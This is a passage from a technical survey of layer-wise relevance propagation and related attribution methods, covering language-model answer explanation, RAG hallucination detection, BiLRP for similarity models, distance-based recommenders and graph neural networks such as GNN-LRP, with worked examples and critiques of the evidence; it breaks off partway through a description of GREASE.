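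The choice of score matters too. In Nguyen's tests, rankings based on a token's raw score and on its log-probability had a correlation of 0.57. The log-probability also takes into account the scores of all the other tokens in the vocabulary. If $z_y$ is the raw score of the generated token $y$ and $p_v$ the probability of token $v$, the gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x} - \sum_v p_v \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x}$$

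A word that raises every token's score equally can receive relevance for the raw score but none for the log-probability. This also applies to LRP, because it can be run as a modified gradient calculation. Another option is to explain the difference between two candidate tokens' scores, as in the test on singular and plural verbs.

Nguyen also found a correlation of only 0.47 between rankings for the probability and the log-probability. This difference would disappear with LRP if the pass began with the true gradient of the chosen score, because at any one input the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by $p_y$, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

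To explain a whole answer, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of all its tokens:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the output before token $t$. LRP can start from all these positions at once, because its rules pass relevance on in proportion to the amount received. One pass gives the same result as adding up a separate pass for each token. However, the sum can hide cases where a prompt word supports one part of an answer and counts against another.

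A deletion test must measure the same output that the explanation covers. For an explanation of a whole answer, Nguyen recommends removing tokens only from the prompt and recalculating the score of the original answer. If the model wrote a new answer instead, the test would not measure how the removed tokens affected the original one.

### Detecting unsupported answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages from a document collection along with the user's question. The model can still give answers that the passages don't support, an error known as hallucination. *LRP4RAG* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses relevance to detect such answers, on the assumption that they depend less on the passages.

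LRP4RAG runs LRP for each token of an answer and collects the relevance of every word in the passage. One version turns these scores into a fixed-length list and trains a classifier on it. The other version, which needs no training, selects the 20% of sentences with the highest average relevance and also prompts a language model to pick the most important sentences. The language model then compares the two selections with each other and with the answer, and classifies the answer as supported or unsupported.

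The first dataset, RAGTruth, contains 989 human-labelled answers from each of two Llama models. The table gives the accuracy of several methods, including SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between multiple answers to the same question. The row for the more common label is calculated from the share of each label in the data.

| Method | Llama-7B answers | Llama-13B answers |
|---|---|---|
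| Always choose the more common label | 51.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt | 54.39% | 57.84% |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3.5 | 54.29% | 47.93% |
| Llama-7B fine-tuned for detection | 61.57% | 64.90% |
| Threshold on average relevance | 60.16% | 59.36% |
| Best classifier on relevance scores | 69.16% | 69.87% |
| Relevance plus language-model checks | 73.41% | 71.70% |

Supported answers had higher relevance on average, but the difference was too small to be very useful by itself. For Llama-13B, a simple threshold did no better than calling every answer supported. The classifiers did better, although the best one was different for each model. The support vector machine that reached 69.16% on the first set reached only 63.60% on the second.

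On 2,000 samples from another dataset, Dolly-15k, the version with language-model checks reached 77.2% and 76.2% for two Qwen models. This was 4.1 and 5.1 percentage points better than SEP, a detector that uses the model's hidden states. GPT-4 supplied the Dolly-15k labels, so some may be wrong.

These results show that relevance scores can help detect hallucinations, but they are weak evidence that the scores are faithful. A classifier can use any pattern that differs between supported and unsupported answers, even if the scores rank the words wrongly. Passage length could produce such a pattern, since Hu and colleagues found that hallucinations became more common as passages got longer, and length may also affect the distribution of relevance. In the version with language-model checks, some of the accuracy may come from the checks.

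The published formulas raise a further doubt. For a matrix product $C = AB$, Hu and colleagues give the rule

$$R_A = (R_C\, B^\top) \odot A, \qquad R_B = (A^\top R_C) \odot B$$

The factors of the second product are written here in the order that the dimensions require. Unlike AttnLRP, this rule does not divide by the output $C$. In the attention head with an output and relevance of 1.4, the values would receive 1.12 and 0.84, and so would the attention weights, which would raise the total from 1.4 to 3.92. If the software follows this formula, the detector works with scores that do not conserve relevance.

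*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) used relevance to change the model's output. It applied AttnLRP to models that answer questions about images and sound. Wrong answers often came with less relevance on the image or audio tokens. The paper's method, LIME (unrelated to the older LIME for text classifiers), adjusts the keys and values while the model generates its answer, so that these tokens receive more relevance. A penalty keeps the predictions close to the original ones.

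On questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, the adjustment raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.83% to 87.89%. It also reduced the share of image descriptions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image from 52% to 42.7%, but the model then mentioned 72% of the objects that were present, down from 75.2%.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the relevance changed the answers, but it doesn't establish that the original scores were faithful. The adjustment alters keys and values in every layer, and it could help even if the score only roughly tracks how the model uses the image. A more direct test would remove the image regions or source sentences with the highest relevance and check whether this changes the answer more than removing others of the same size.

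## Models that compare two inputs: text similarity and product matching

A search engine compares a query with each document, and a shop can look for matching products by comparing their photographs. Many such models are Siamese encoders, which use one network to turn both inputs into embeddings and then compare the embeddings. The comparison is often a dot product:

$$y(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\, \phi_m(x')$$

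Here $\phi_m(x)$ is coordinate $m$ of the embedding of $x$, and $h$ is the number of coordinates. Matrix factorisation computes its scores in the same way, from a user embedding and a product embedding.

Each term is a product, which poses the same difficulty for LRP as LSTM gates and attention weights do. Here, though, both factors are signals of the same kind, and neither is a gate. A coordinate raises the score only if it has the same sign in both embeddings.

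### Why the score belongs to pairs

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start with a linear encoder, $\phi(x) = Wx$. Multiplying out the dot product gives

$$y(x, x') = \sum_{i,i'} (w_i \cdot w_{i'})\, x_i\, x'_{i'}$$

where $w_i$ is column $i$ of the matrix $W$. Every term contains one feature from each input, so the natural unit of explanation is a pair of features.

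Their method, BiLRP, extends this idea to deep networks. It runs LRP separately from each coordinate of each embedding. If $R_i^{(m)}$ is the relevance of feature $i$ for coordinate $m$ of the first embedding, and $R_{i'}'^{(m)}$ is the same for the second, conservation means that

$$\phi_m(x) = \sum_i R_i^{(m)}, \qquad \phi_m(x') = \sum_{i'} R_{i'}'^{(m)}$$

Substituting these sums into the dot product and collecting the terms for each pair gives

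$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_i^{(m)}\, R_{i'}'^{(m)}$$

For example, suppose an encoder with two coordinates compares "cheap hotel" with "budget hotel", and LRP gives these relevances:

| Text | Word | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | cheap | 1 | 2 |
| First | hotel | 2 | −1 |
| Second | budget | 1 | 1 |
| Second | hotel | 2 | −1 |

The embeddings are (3, 1) and (3, 0), so the similarity score is 9. "Cheap" and "budget" receive 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 as a pair. The full result is a small matrix:

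| | budget | hotel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| hotel | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 9 |

With real embeddings, one first sums the relevance over each token's input coordinates. Summing after the multiplication gives the same matrix.

Eberle and colleagues originally derive BiLRP by passing relevance from pairs of neurons to pairs in the layer below. Calculating this directly would mean storing a number for every pair in a layer. They prove that the $2h$ separate passes give exactly the same scores. They also prove that the pair scores sum to the similarity score in ReLU networks without biases.

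### The gamma rule and a test with known matches

If every pass through such a network uses the basic rule, BiLRP is equivalent to Hessian×Product, which multiplies two input values by the second derivative of the score with respect to both. This corresponds to the equality between LRP and Gradient×Input for single inputs. Eberle and colleagues therefore use the gamma rule, which reduces the influence of negative contributions by multiplying positive weights by $1 + \gamma$ before calculating the shares. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the basic rule.

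One test of BiLRP used a task with a known answer. A network received two sequences of six digits and learned to count the matches between them almost perfectly, so a correct explanation should give relevance only to matching digits. Hessian×Product found most of the pattern but added some spurious negative scores. BiLRP with $\gamma = 0.09$ greatly reduced these and agreed best with the true matches. In a real application the true matches are unknown, so users can't choose $\gamma$ by comparing explanations with them.

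### Two heatmaps instead of a matrix

A simpler approach treats one embedding as fixed weights and explains the other with ordinary LRP, then swaps their roles. *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (2020) uses a similar method for a model that compares an image with stored examples. It treats the similarity layer as linear, applies the epsilon rule and produces a pair of heatmaps, specifically to avoid the more complex BiLRP.

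For a dot product, these heatmaps contain the totals of the BiLRP matrix, apart from the relevance of biases and stabilisers. If the second embedding (3, 0) is treated as fixed weights in the hotel example, "cheap" receives 1 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 3 and the first "hotel" receives 2 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 6. Computing the heatmaps takes only two backward passes, however many coordinates the embeddings have.

The totals don't show which words matched, and a word's positive and negative pair scores can cancel. Each heatmap also adds up to the full score of 9, so adding scores across heatmaps counts some relevance twice. If the example encoder is linear, removing "cheap" lowers the score by 3, removing "budget" lowers it by 4, and removing both lowers it by only 4, because the 3 for their pair is in both totals.

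### Text similarity in transformers

In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) applied BiLRP to the transformers BERT, mBERT (multilingual BERT), SBERT and SGPT. SBERT and SGPT had additional training on sentence similarity. Each backward pass used the CP-LRP rules for attention and normalisation, an LRP rule for the activation function where the model needed one, and the basic rule elsewhere. They did not use the gamma rule, so any advantage over Hessian×Product comes from the transformer rules.

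They first trained a BERT model to count the nouns that two sentences share, a task where the correct word pairs are known. The sentences came from the Semantic Textual Similarity benchmark (STSb), a collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. They then compared each explanation with the true noun matches by cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for comparing the token embeddings directly, and 0.62 for Hessian×Product. The model's own counts were good but imperfect on new sentences (a rank correlation of 0.89), so some of the disagreement may reflect the model's behavior rather than errors in the explanations.

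Vasileiou and Eberle also ran a test with the models' ordinary similarity scores. They summed each token's relevance over the other sentence, then started from an empty sentence and restored the tokens from most to least relevant. As they did so, they measured how far the partial sentence's embedding was from the full sentence's. The table gives the area under the resulting distance curve on STSb; lower is better.

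| Method | BERT | mBERT | SBERT | SGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 10.28 | 6.16 | 17.19 | 24.41 |
| Token embeddings | 10.86 | 5.98 | 16.94 | 23.65 |
| Hessian×Product | 10.97 | 5.82 | 17.20 | 23.22 |
| BiLRP | 7.80 | 4.92 | 14.52 | 22.70 |

BiLRP performed best on every model, although its lead on SGPT was small. Hessian×Product did no better than random on BERT and SBERT, which is consistent with the loss of relevance in normalisation layers. Vasileiou and Eberle found that Hessian×Product's scores in SBERT were unrelated to the embedding's values, whereas BiLRP's scores rose with them. Setting the biases to zero closed the remaining gap between BiLRP's scores and the embedding's values.

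However, the test provides little evidence about pairs, because it uses only the totals for each token, which two ordinary LRP passes would give almost as well. It also measures how quickly a sentence regains its own embedding and doesn't check its similarity to the other sentence. A more direct test would be to remove a high-scoring pair of words, one from each sentence, and recompute the similarity.

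### What the word pairs revealed

Vasileiou and Eberle then added up the pair scores by part of speech over all 1,379 sentence pairs in the STSb test set. For BERT with averaged token vectors, the pair with the most relevance was the two separator markers, which the tokenizer adds to every sentence, so their match is unrelated to meaning. In SBERT, this pair had much less relevance, and the largest totals were for noun–noun, noun–separator and noun–verb pairs. SBERT's similarity scores also agreed far better with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.847, compared with 0.473 for BERT.

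These totals show how much of the overall similarity each type of pair accounts for, so they partly reflect how common each part of speech is. The researchers also averaged over occurrences, which shows how strongly a model responds to a type of pair when it occurs. Rare pairs then stood out, such as "yes" with "yes" and "no" with "no" in SBERT.

The multilingual experiment compared sentences in English, German, Russian and Chinese. Correlations with human ratings were between 0.473 and 0.585 when both sentences were in the same language, but only 0.248 to 0.355 when one was in English and the other was a translation. BiLRP assigned less relevance to noun–noun and verb–verb word pairs in English–German sentence pairs than in English-only ones. In one example, the English sentences matched on "eating", while the German ones matched more on the article "eine". These results suggest that mBERT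 often fails to connect a word with its translation.

On 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, the models were accurate for very similar sentences but less accurate for dissimilar ones. The top word pairs for SBERT and BERT were mostly identical or related words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia" and, in dissimilar sentences, "tumor" with "cancer". Word matching could explain the errors, because two sentences about the same disease can make different claims. SGPT's top word pairs included more names of gene-regulating molecules, which Vasileiou and Eberle interpret as better use of specialist vocabulary. But they also included "of" with "cervical", and five top pairs per group are too few to establish a difference in strategy.

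BiLRP is slow mainly because it needs many passes. With 768 embedding coordinates, a sentence pair needs 1,536 passes, which took about two minutes on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. One can store a sentence's results and reuse them in later comparisons, which would help a search engine that compares many queries with the same documents.

### An alternative based on integrated gradients

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, also assign scores to pairs of tokens. As in integrated gradients, they average the encoder's derivatives along the line from a reference input to each real one. The resulting matrix, an integrated Jacobian, has a row for each embedding coordinate and a column for each input feature. If $J_a$ and $J_b$ are the matrices for inputs $a$ and $b$, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the references, the score for features $i$ and $j$ is

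$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i\, (J_a^\top J_b)_{ij}\, (b - r_b)_j$$

The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out that both methods multiply two matrices of this kind. BiLRP computes them with its propagation rules, while the other method computes them from averaged gradients.

The scores sum to the model's output, with an error that shrinks as the number of steps along the line grows. This requires the reference to have zero similarity with every input. Möller and colleagues therefore subtract the reference's embedding from all others, replace cosine similarity with a dot product and retrain the model. For the best model, rank correlation with human ratings, measured with cosine similarity, fell from 0.876 to 0.859. Unlike BiLRP, the method cannot explain an existing model without these changes.

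Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings. BiLRP can treat these lengths as constants, as CP-LRP does with the normalisation factor. This divides every pair score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change, but the explanation ignores how each word affects the lengths.

Möller and colleagues call their scores provably correct because they add up to the output. As with conservation in LRP, a correct total doesn't show that each pair received the right share. Vasileiou and Eberle did not include this method in their comparison, so their results don't show which of the two methods is more faithful.

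In its analysis of 1,000 sentence pairs, the 5% of token pairs with the largest absolute scores added up to 77% of the similarity on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The many smaller scores, some of them negative, can therefore change the total a great deal. A picture that shows only the strongest connections may mislead readers about why two sentences scored as they did.

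### From photographs to products

Eberle and colleagues also used BiLRP on VGG-16, a convolutional network for classifying photographs. They saved time by projecting its last feature layer onto 100 random directions, which reduced the number of passes. In one pair of photographs, each showing a large animal, the similarity came mainly from a small white calf elsewhere in the first picture.

On portraits, the explanations for the last feature layer concentrated on the eyes or nose, while those for a middle layer covered more of the face. The researchers suspected that the last layer had lost details needed to tell people apart. Linear classifiers supported this. On one set of faces, they reached 19% accuracy when trained on the last layer and 62% when trained on the middle layer. Part of the difference may be because the middle layer outputs eight times as many numbers for images of this size.

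In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Explainable Recommendations*, Bharadhwaj (2018) used VGG-16 to match product images from Amazon. The data contained four relations between products: customers viewed both, bought one after viewing the other, bought one and later the other, or bought both together. Bharadhwaj started with weights from an image classification task and trained the network further on the product relations.

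The model turns two images into feature vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ and computes a distance and a probability that the products are related:

$$d_u(x_i, x_j) = (x_i - x_j)\, M^{(u)} (x_i - x_j)^\top, \qquad P_u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d_u(x_i, x_j) - q}}$$

The matrix $M^{(u)}$ weights the features for user $u$, and $q$ is a constant learned in training. If $q$ is 3, a distance of 2 gives a probability of 0.73 and a distance of 0 gives 0.95. For a query image, the model recommends the products with the highest probability in each category. Bharadhwaj then uses the epsilon rule to highlight the pixels in both images that led to the match.

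This recommender represents the user only through the matrix $M^{(u)}$, rather than taking a purchase history as input. If LRP treats $M^{(u)}$ as fixed weights, the matrix receives no relevance, so the heatmap cannot separate the user's taste from the general resemblance between the two products. Comparing heatmaps for the same pair of images across different users would help separate them.

### The evidence for the heatmaps

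The paper's table of results reports only prediction accuracy, which would be the same without LRP, so it doesn't show how good the explanations are. With the largest weighting matrix, accuracy ranged from 62.2% for digital music bought together to 90.9% for musical instruments bought after viewing another. Bharadhwaj reports slightly better results than those of an earlier model by McAuley and colleagues.

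To test the explanations, Bharadhwaj took correctly predicted pairs, replaced pixels with random values and recorded the fall in accuracy. The figure compares several values of $\varepsilon$ but includes no random pixel order or gradient method, so it can show which value worked best but not whether LRP found the important pixels. A random baseline is especially important here because noise anywhere in an image can move its features away from those of the matching product and break the match.

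The remaining evidence is a few example heatmaps. One pair shows two cameras that customers had viewed together, and another set shows three golf products recommended for a golf-related query. Bharadhwaj calls the recommendation heatmaps "a little noisy" and takes this as a sign of uncertainty about which pixels were relevant. The noise could also come from the method, because in a ReLU network like VGG-16 the epsilon rule with a small $\varepsilon$ is close to Gradient×Input, and Eberle and colleagues note that gradients become increasingly noisy in deep networks.

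### The missing rule for distances

Bharadhwaj gives the epsilon rule for neurons that compute weighted sums, but no rule for the distance layer. Bharadhwaj also does not specify whether the backward pass starts from the probability or from the value $q - d$ used to compute it. This makes it unclear which features count for or against a match.

An example, which is not from the paper, shows how much depends on the choice. The feature vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1), with equal weights, have squared differences of 1 and 1, so $d = 2$. If the pass starts from $q - d$, splitting the distance by coordinate gives each coordinate a relevance of −1. Every difference then counts against the match, and all the positive relevance goes to the constant $q$. Two identical photographs would have a distance of 0, so no pixel would receive any relevance.

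One can also expand the squared distance:

$$-d = -\lVert x \rVert^2 - \lVert x' \rVert^2 + 2\, x \cdot x' = -4 - 2 + 4$$

The final 4 comes from the first coordinate, the only one that is non-zero in both vectors, and this coordinate now counts in favour of the match. A third option is to split the relevance by coordinate and then apply the basic rule to the subtraction. The first difference is 2 − 1, so its relevance of −1 becomes −2 for the first image and 1 for the second.

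| Treatment | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| One score per difference | −1 | −1 |
| Basic rule applied to the subtraction | −2 and 1 | 0 and −1 |
| Expanded distance: each image alone | −4 and −1 | 0 and −1 |
| Expanded distance: the pair | 4 | 0 |

All three treatments conserve the total of −2, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. Depending on the treatment, though, a heatmap could present the same shared feature as a reason for or against the recommendation. If $M^{(u)}$ has nonzero off-diagonal entries, the distance also contains products of different coordinates, and splitting it by coordinate requires choosing how to divide those products.

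Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, give a rule for distances that splits a squared distance by coordinate and treats one of the two points as a constant. This suits anomaly detection, which needs to explain why a distance is large, but a recommender needs to explain why a distance is small.

Kauffmann and colleagues require the constant point to be at the origin if LRP is to continue into a neural network. In the illustration, the second coordinate of (2, 0) is zero, as it would be for an inactive ReLU neuron, but its difference from the other vector has a relevance of −1. LRP would have to trace that relevance through a neuron that passed on no signal. When the constant point is the origin, an inactive neuron adds nothing to the distance and receives no relevance.

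*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) instead passes relevance through a term that is linear in the input. Such a term appears when a model compares two distances. If $x$ is the query and $a$ and $b$ are two candidate products, then

$$\lVert x - b \rVert^2 - \lVert x - a \rVert^2 = 2\,(a - b) \cdot x + \lVert b \rVert^2 - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

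Subtracting one squared distance from the other cancels the squared length of $x$, and the ordinary rules apply to what is left. For the query (2, 0) and the candidates $a$ = (1, 1) and $b$ = (0, 1), the squared distance to $b$ minus the squared distance to $a$ is 5 − 2 = 3. The query's first coordinate receives 4 and the constant receives −1. This decomposition explains why the model ranked one product above another, which is often what a customer wants to know, but it assigns relevance only to the query image.

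BiLRP could explain the distance in terms of both images. The expanded distance has three terms, all dot products, two of them between an image and itself, so BiLRP could explain each one separately. With a user-specific matrix, this works if $M^{(u)} = LL^\top$ for some matrix $L$, because multiplying the feature vectors by $L$ turns the weighted distance into an ordinary one. Testing this on product images would require changing matching regions in both photographs and checking whether the distance grows more than it does after equally large changes elsewhere.

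## Graph models of texts and of user–item interactions

A graph, which consists of nodes joined by edges, can also represent a sentence or a shop's sales records. In a sentence graph, the nodes are words and the edges are grammatical links. In a user–item graph, the nodes are customers and products, and each edge links a customer to a product they bought, rated or clicked on.

A graph neural network keeps a vector for every node and updates it in each layer using the vectors of the node's neighbours. After several layers, a node's vector also depends on nodes several edges away, and an output layer turns the final vectors into a score.

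### Passing relevance back along the edges

In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type, one layer computes for each node $K$

$$z_K = \sum_J \lambda_{JK}\, h_J, \qquad h'_K = \max(0,\ W^\top z_K)$$

Here $h_J$ is the current vector of node $J$, $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight of the edge from $J$ to $K$, and $W$ is a learned weight matrix. Each node usually has an edge to itself so that it keeps some of its own information.

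The edge weights multiply the node vectors, so LRP again needs a rule for products. *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* (Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues, 2019) treats the edge weights as fixed parts of the model, because giving them relevance would make conservation hard to satisfy. With the edge weights fixed, the layer computes ordinary weighted sums, and LRP returns relevance to each neighbour in proportion to its contribution to the sum. CP-LRP treats attention weights the same way.

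For example, suppose a one-layer network processes "not good". An edge of weight 0.5 joins the two words, and each word has an edge of weight 1 to itself. The embeddings are (0, 2) for "not" and (2, 0) for "good". At each node, one hidden neuron computes the first coordinate minus the second, and another computes their sum. To get its score, the network doubles the first neuron's value, subtracts the second's, and adds up the results over both nodes.

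| Node | $z_K$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (1, 2) | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| good | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |

The score is −4. At the node "good", the two neurons have relevances of 2 and −3. The basic rule sends 4 − 2 = 2 back to "good" and −2 − 1 = −3 along the edge to "not". The node "not" has its own relevance of −3, which splits into −2 for "not" and −1 for "good". In total, "not" receives −3 − 2 = −5 and "good" receives 2 − 1 = 1.

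### Pictures of the hidden layers

Schwarzenberg and colleagues applied LRP to a GCN that classified sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. Each sentence was a separate graph, with words as nodes and edges from an automatic parser. There were no nodes for whole documents. The network had two graph layers followed by max-pooling and an output layer, and it reached a weighted F1 score of 0.822.

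They used the $z^+$ rule, which counts only positive weights:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i\, w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k h_k\, w_{kj}^+}\, R_j$$

The rule requires non-negative inputs. The researchers therefore moved the ReLU before the sum over neighbours and used a different rule for the word embeddings, which contain negative numbers. They also trained the network without biases and kept the output layer's weights non-negative. The method thus explains a network designed to suit it, and its scores cannot show evidence against a class.

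A GCN keeps one vector per word in every layer, so the researchers could draw each layer's relevance on the same sentence graph, using thicker edges where more relevance passed between two layers. In one sentence that the network correctly classified as "result", most of the relevance came from "total", "patients" and "116". The network had collected information from these words at the node "116" in two steps. "Randomized" became more relevant after the first graph layer, where it had combined with "were". A single heatmap of the input words would not show these steps.

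To test the method, the researchers deleted edges in order of their total relevance across the layers. Performance fell much faster when they deleted the most relevant edges first than when they deleted the least relevant first. This shows that the ranking contains some information about what the model used, but the researchers describe no comparison with random deletion or another explanation method.

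### GNN-LRP: scores for whole paths

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, argue that the graph is the real input. It enters the calculation once per layer, so in a network with $T$ layers and no biases, each term of the score contains a product of $T$ edge weights, and doubling every edge weight multiplies the score by $2^T$. Their method, GNN-LRP, therefore assigns relevance to walks, which are sequences of nodes with one node for each layer from the input upwards. A walk can stay at the same node or return to an earlier one.

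For a GCN, the rule is

$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'} \sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\; R_{kL\dots}$$

where $j$ is a neuron of node $J$, $k$ is a neuron of node $K$, and $L\dots$ are the nodes that the walk visits afterwards. The weight $w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$ comes from the gamma rule. Ordinary LRP would add up the relevance that $j$ receives from all the nodes above it. GNN-LRP adds up only the neurons of one node $K$, so it keeps the different routes apart.

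In the "not good" example, each walk has one step:

| | To "not" | To "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "not" | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| From "good" | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | −3 | −1 | −4 |

The row totals are the ordinary word scores. The separate entries show that "good" raised the score by 2 at its own node and lowered it by 1 at the node "not".

They also predict the effect of removals better. If we remove the node "good" and its edges, the only remaining walk goes from "not" to itself and has a relevance of −2, which matches the network's score. Subtracting the word score of "good" would wrongly predict −5. If we delete only the edge between the words, the two remaining walks add up to 0, which is also correct. The predictions are exact here because the remaining neurons stay active or inactive as before, but in general they are approximations.

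A relevant walk between two words shows that the edge between them carried relevant information, but it does not prove that the network combined their meanings. A network without ReLUs would also have such walks, even though each word's embedding would add a separate amount to the score.

### Word combinations in film reviews

Schnake and colleagues trained a GCN to classify sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative, using grammatical links as edges. They give the number of layers as two in one place and three in another. The model was about 77% accurate. They set $\gamma = 3$ to explain the difference between its positive and negative scores.

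In one sentence with mixed sentiment, walks through "the best movies" had positive relevance and those through "boring pictures" had negative relevance. Unlike the GCN, a bag-of-words model, which has no edges, treated "like" as positive even though it followed "didn't".

The walks also helped explain errors. The GCN classified a sarcastic sentence as positive, and the relevant walks covered short phrases such as "more entertained" without reaching the words that revealed the sarcasm. This is partly because a walk cannot have more steps than the network has layers. In another sentence, "Hugh Grant" counted as positive and "Sandra Bullock" as negative.

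Averaging each walk's relevance over the whole dataset revealed a similar bias without the need to inspect individual sentences. The most positive single words were "solidly", "wonderfully" and the name "lewis". The most negative combinations included "dead weight" and "no more".

The quantitative comparison included GNNExplainer, which searches for the edges that matter most to a prediction by optimising a weight for each edge. In one test, the researchers started with an empty graph and added words to raise the model's output as quickly as possible. In the other, they removed words while trying to change the output as little as possible. The table gives the areas under the resulting curves.

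| Method | Unit that receives scores | Adding words (higher is better) | Removing words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 15.27 | 22.89 |
| Gradient×Input | Word | 19.34 | 21.43 |
| LRP | Word | 19.58 | 21.16 |
| Gradient×Input | Walk | 19.95 | 20.72 |
| GNN-LRP | Walk | 20.05 | 20.12 |
| GNNExplainer | Edge | 20.23 | 20.37 |

GNNExplainer performed best on the first test and GNN-LRP on the second, so the text results don't support the paper's claim that GNN-LRP was systematically the best method. Scoring walks instead of words improved both LRP and Gradient×Input, which suggests that the connections between words carried useful information.

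The main disadvantage is the number of walks. If every word in a 20-word sentence had four edges, including the one to itself, there would be 20 × 4² = 320 walks through two layers and 1,280 through three. The original procedure needs a separate pass for each walk. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reduces this exponential complexity to polynomial for finding the most relevant walks. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) addresses the related problem of scoring a chosen part of the graph.

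### A recommendation as a sum over purchases

The following illustration applies the same idea to a shop. A customer has bought items $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$, and the model represents the customer by their average, (0.5, 2). The candidate product is $c = (2, 1)$. The score is the dot product:

$$0.5 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 3$$

With $c$ treated as fixed weights, $a$ contributes ½ × (1 × 2 + 0 × 1) = 1 and $b$ contributes ½ × (0 × 2 + 4 × 1) = 2. These contributions are their relevances under the basic rule.

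The relevances don't predict how the score would change if the customer had not made one of the purchases. Without $b$, the average would be (1, 0) and the score 2, a fall of only 1. Without $a$, the average would be (0, 4) and the score would rise to 4, although $a$ has positive relevance. The rule treats the factor of ½ as a constant, but this factor changes with the number of purchases.

A further ambiguity arises if the model also builds the candidate's vector from neighbours. Suppose (2, 1) is the average of the vectors of two earlier buyers, $d = (3, 0)$ and $e = (1, 2)$. The score is now a sum over pairs:

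| | $d$ | $e$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 |

The purchases and the earlier buyers each account for the whole score of 3. Conservation allows four ways to assign the relevance. One could give it all to the purchases, give it all to the buyers, divide it equally between the two sides, or keep the pairs, as BiLRP does. In a larger graph, the same customer or product can also appear on both sides if someone who bought $c$ had also bought $a$.

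### The same sum in a real recommender

LightGCN, a widely used graph recommender, works much like the illustration. It repeatedly replaces each vector with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, with no activation functions, then averages the results over all layers and takes the dot product of the customer's and the product's final vectors.

In *Rethinking Contrastive Learning for Graph Collaborative Filtering*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) write a graph-based recommender's score as a sum over pairs of neighbours. On Amazon book data, an average score involved billions of pairs when the model used neighbours up to three edges away. On the film dataset MovieLens, it involved more than 90% of all possible pairs.

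Most of these pairs may not be needed for good recommendations. Lee and colleagues replaced the learned similarity of each pair with a count of how often the two nodes occurred near observed interactions. On MovieLens, counting only the closest 0.01% of the users' neighbours and 0.1% of the items' neighbours improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 35% over counting all of them. This result does not show that a trained model's score depends on equally few pairs.

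In *xLightGCN*, Johnson and Cohen (2026) calculate each node's exact contribution to a LightGCN score. They first hold the product's vector fixed and divide the score among the nodes near the customer, then hold the customer's vector fixed and divide the score among the nodes near the product. They don't call the method LRP, but LRP's basic rule would give the same node scores if one treated the opposite vector as a constant. As in the illustration, each side's contributions add up to the full score.

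To make the explanation readable, Johnson and Cohen keep the $k$ largest contributions in absolute value on each side and recompute the score from those nodes alone. In an example from Gowalla, a dataset of places that people visited, the full score was 1.9147, and the nodes selected with $k = 15$ gave 1.3250, or about 69% of it. They call this percentage "fidelity". It measures how much of the score the selected nodes reproduce, but does not test how the recommendation would change if someone's visits were missing. Their broader results are averages over 100 random pairs of users and places, so the model would not necessarily recommend those places.

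No published study seems to have applied LRP, under that name, to a real user–item graph. The closest work is *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation* (Xie, Liu and Shen, 2022), which applies the epsilon rule to graphs that change over time. Its tasks include predicting new links, as a recommender does, but its data are road traffic, links between Reddit communities, emails, Facebook posts and co-authorships.

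### GREASE: explaining a recommendation by changing the graph

Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2022), in *GREASE*, look for small changes to the graph that would add a product to a user's list of recommendations or remove it. The method has three steps:

1. It takes the part of the graph within two edges of the user or the product and trains a simpler graph network to reproduce the original model's node vectors there.
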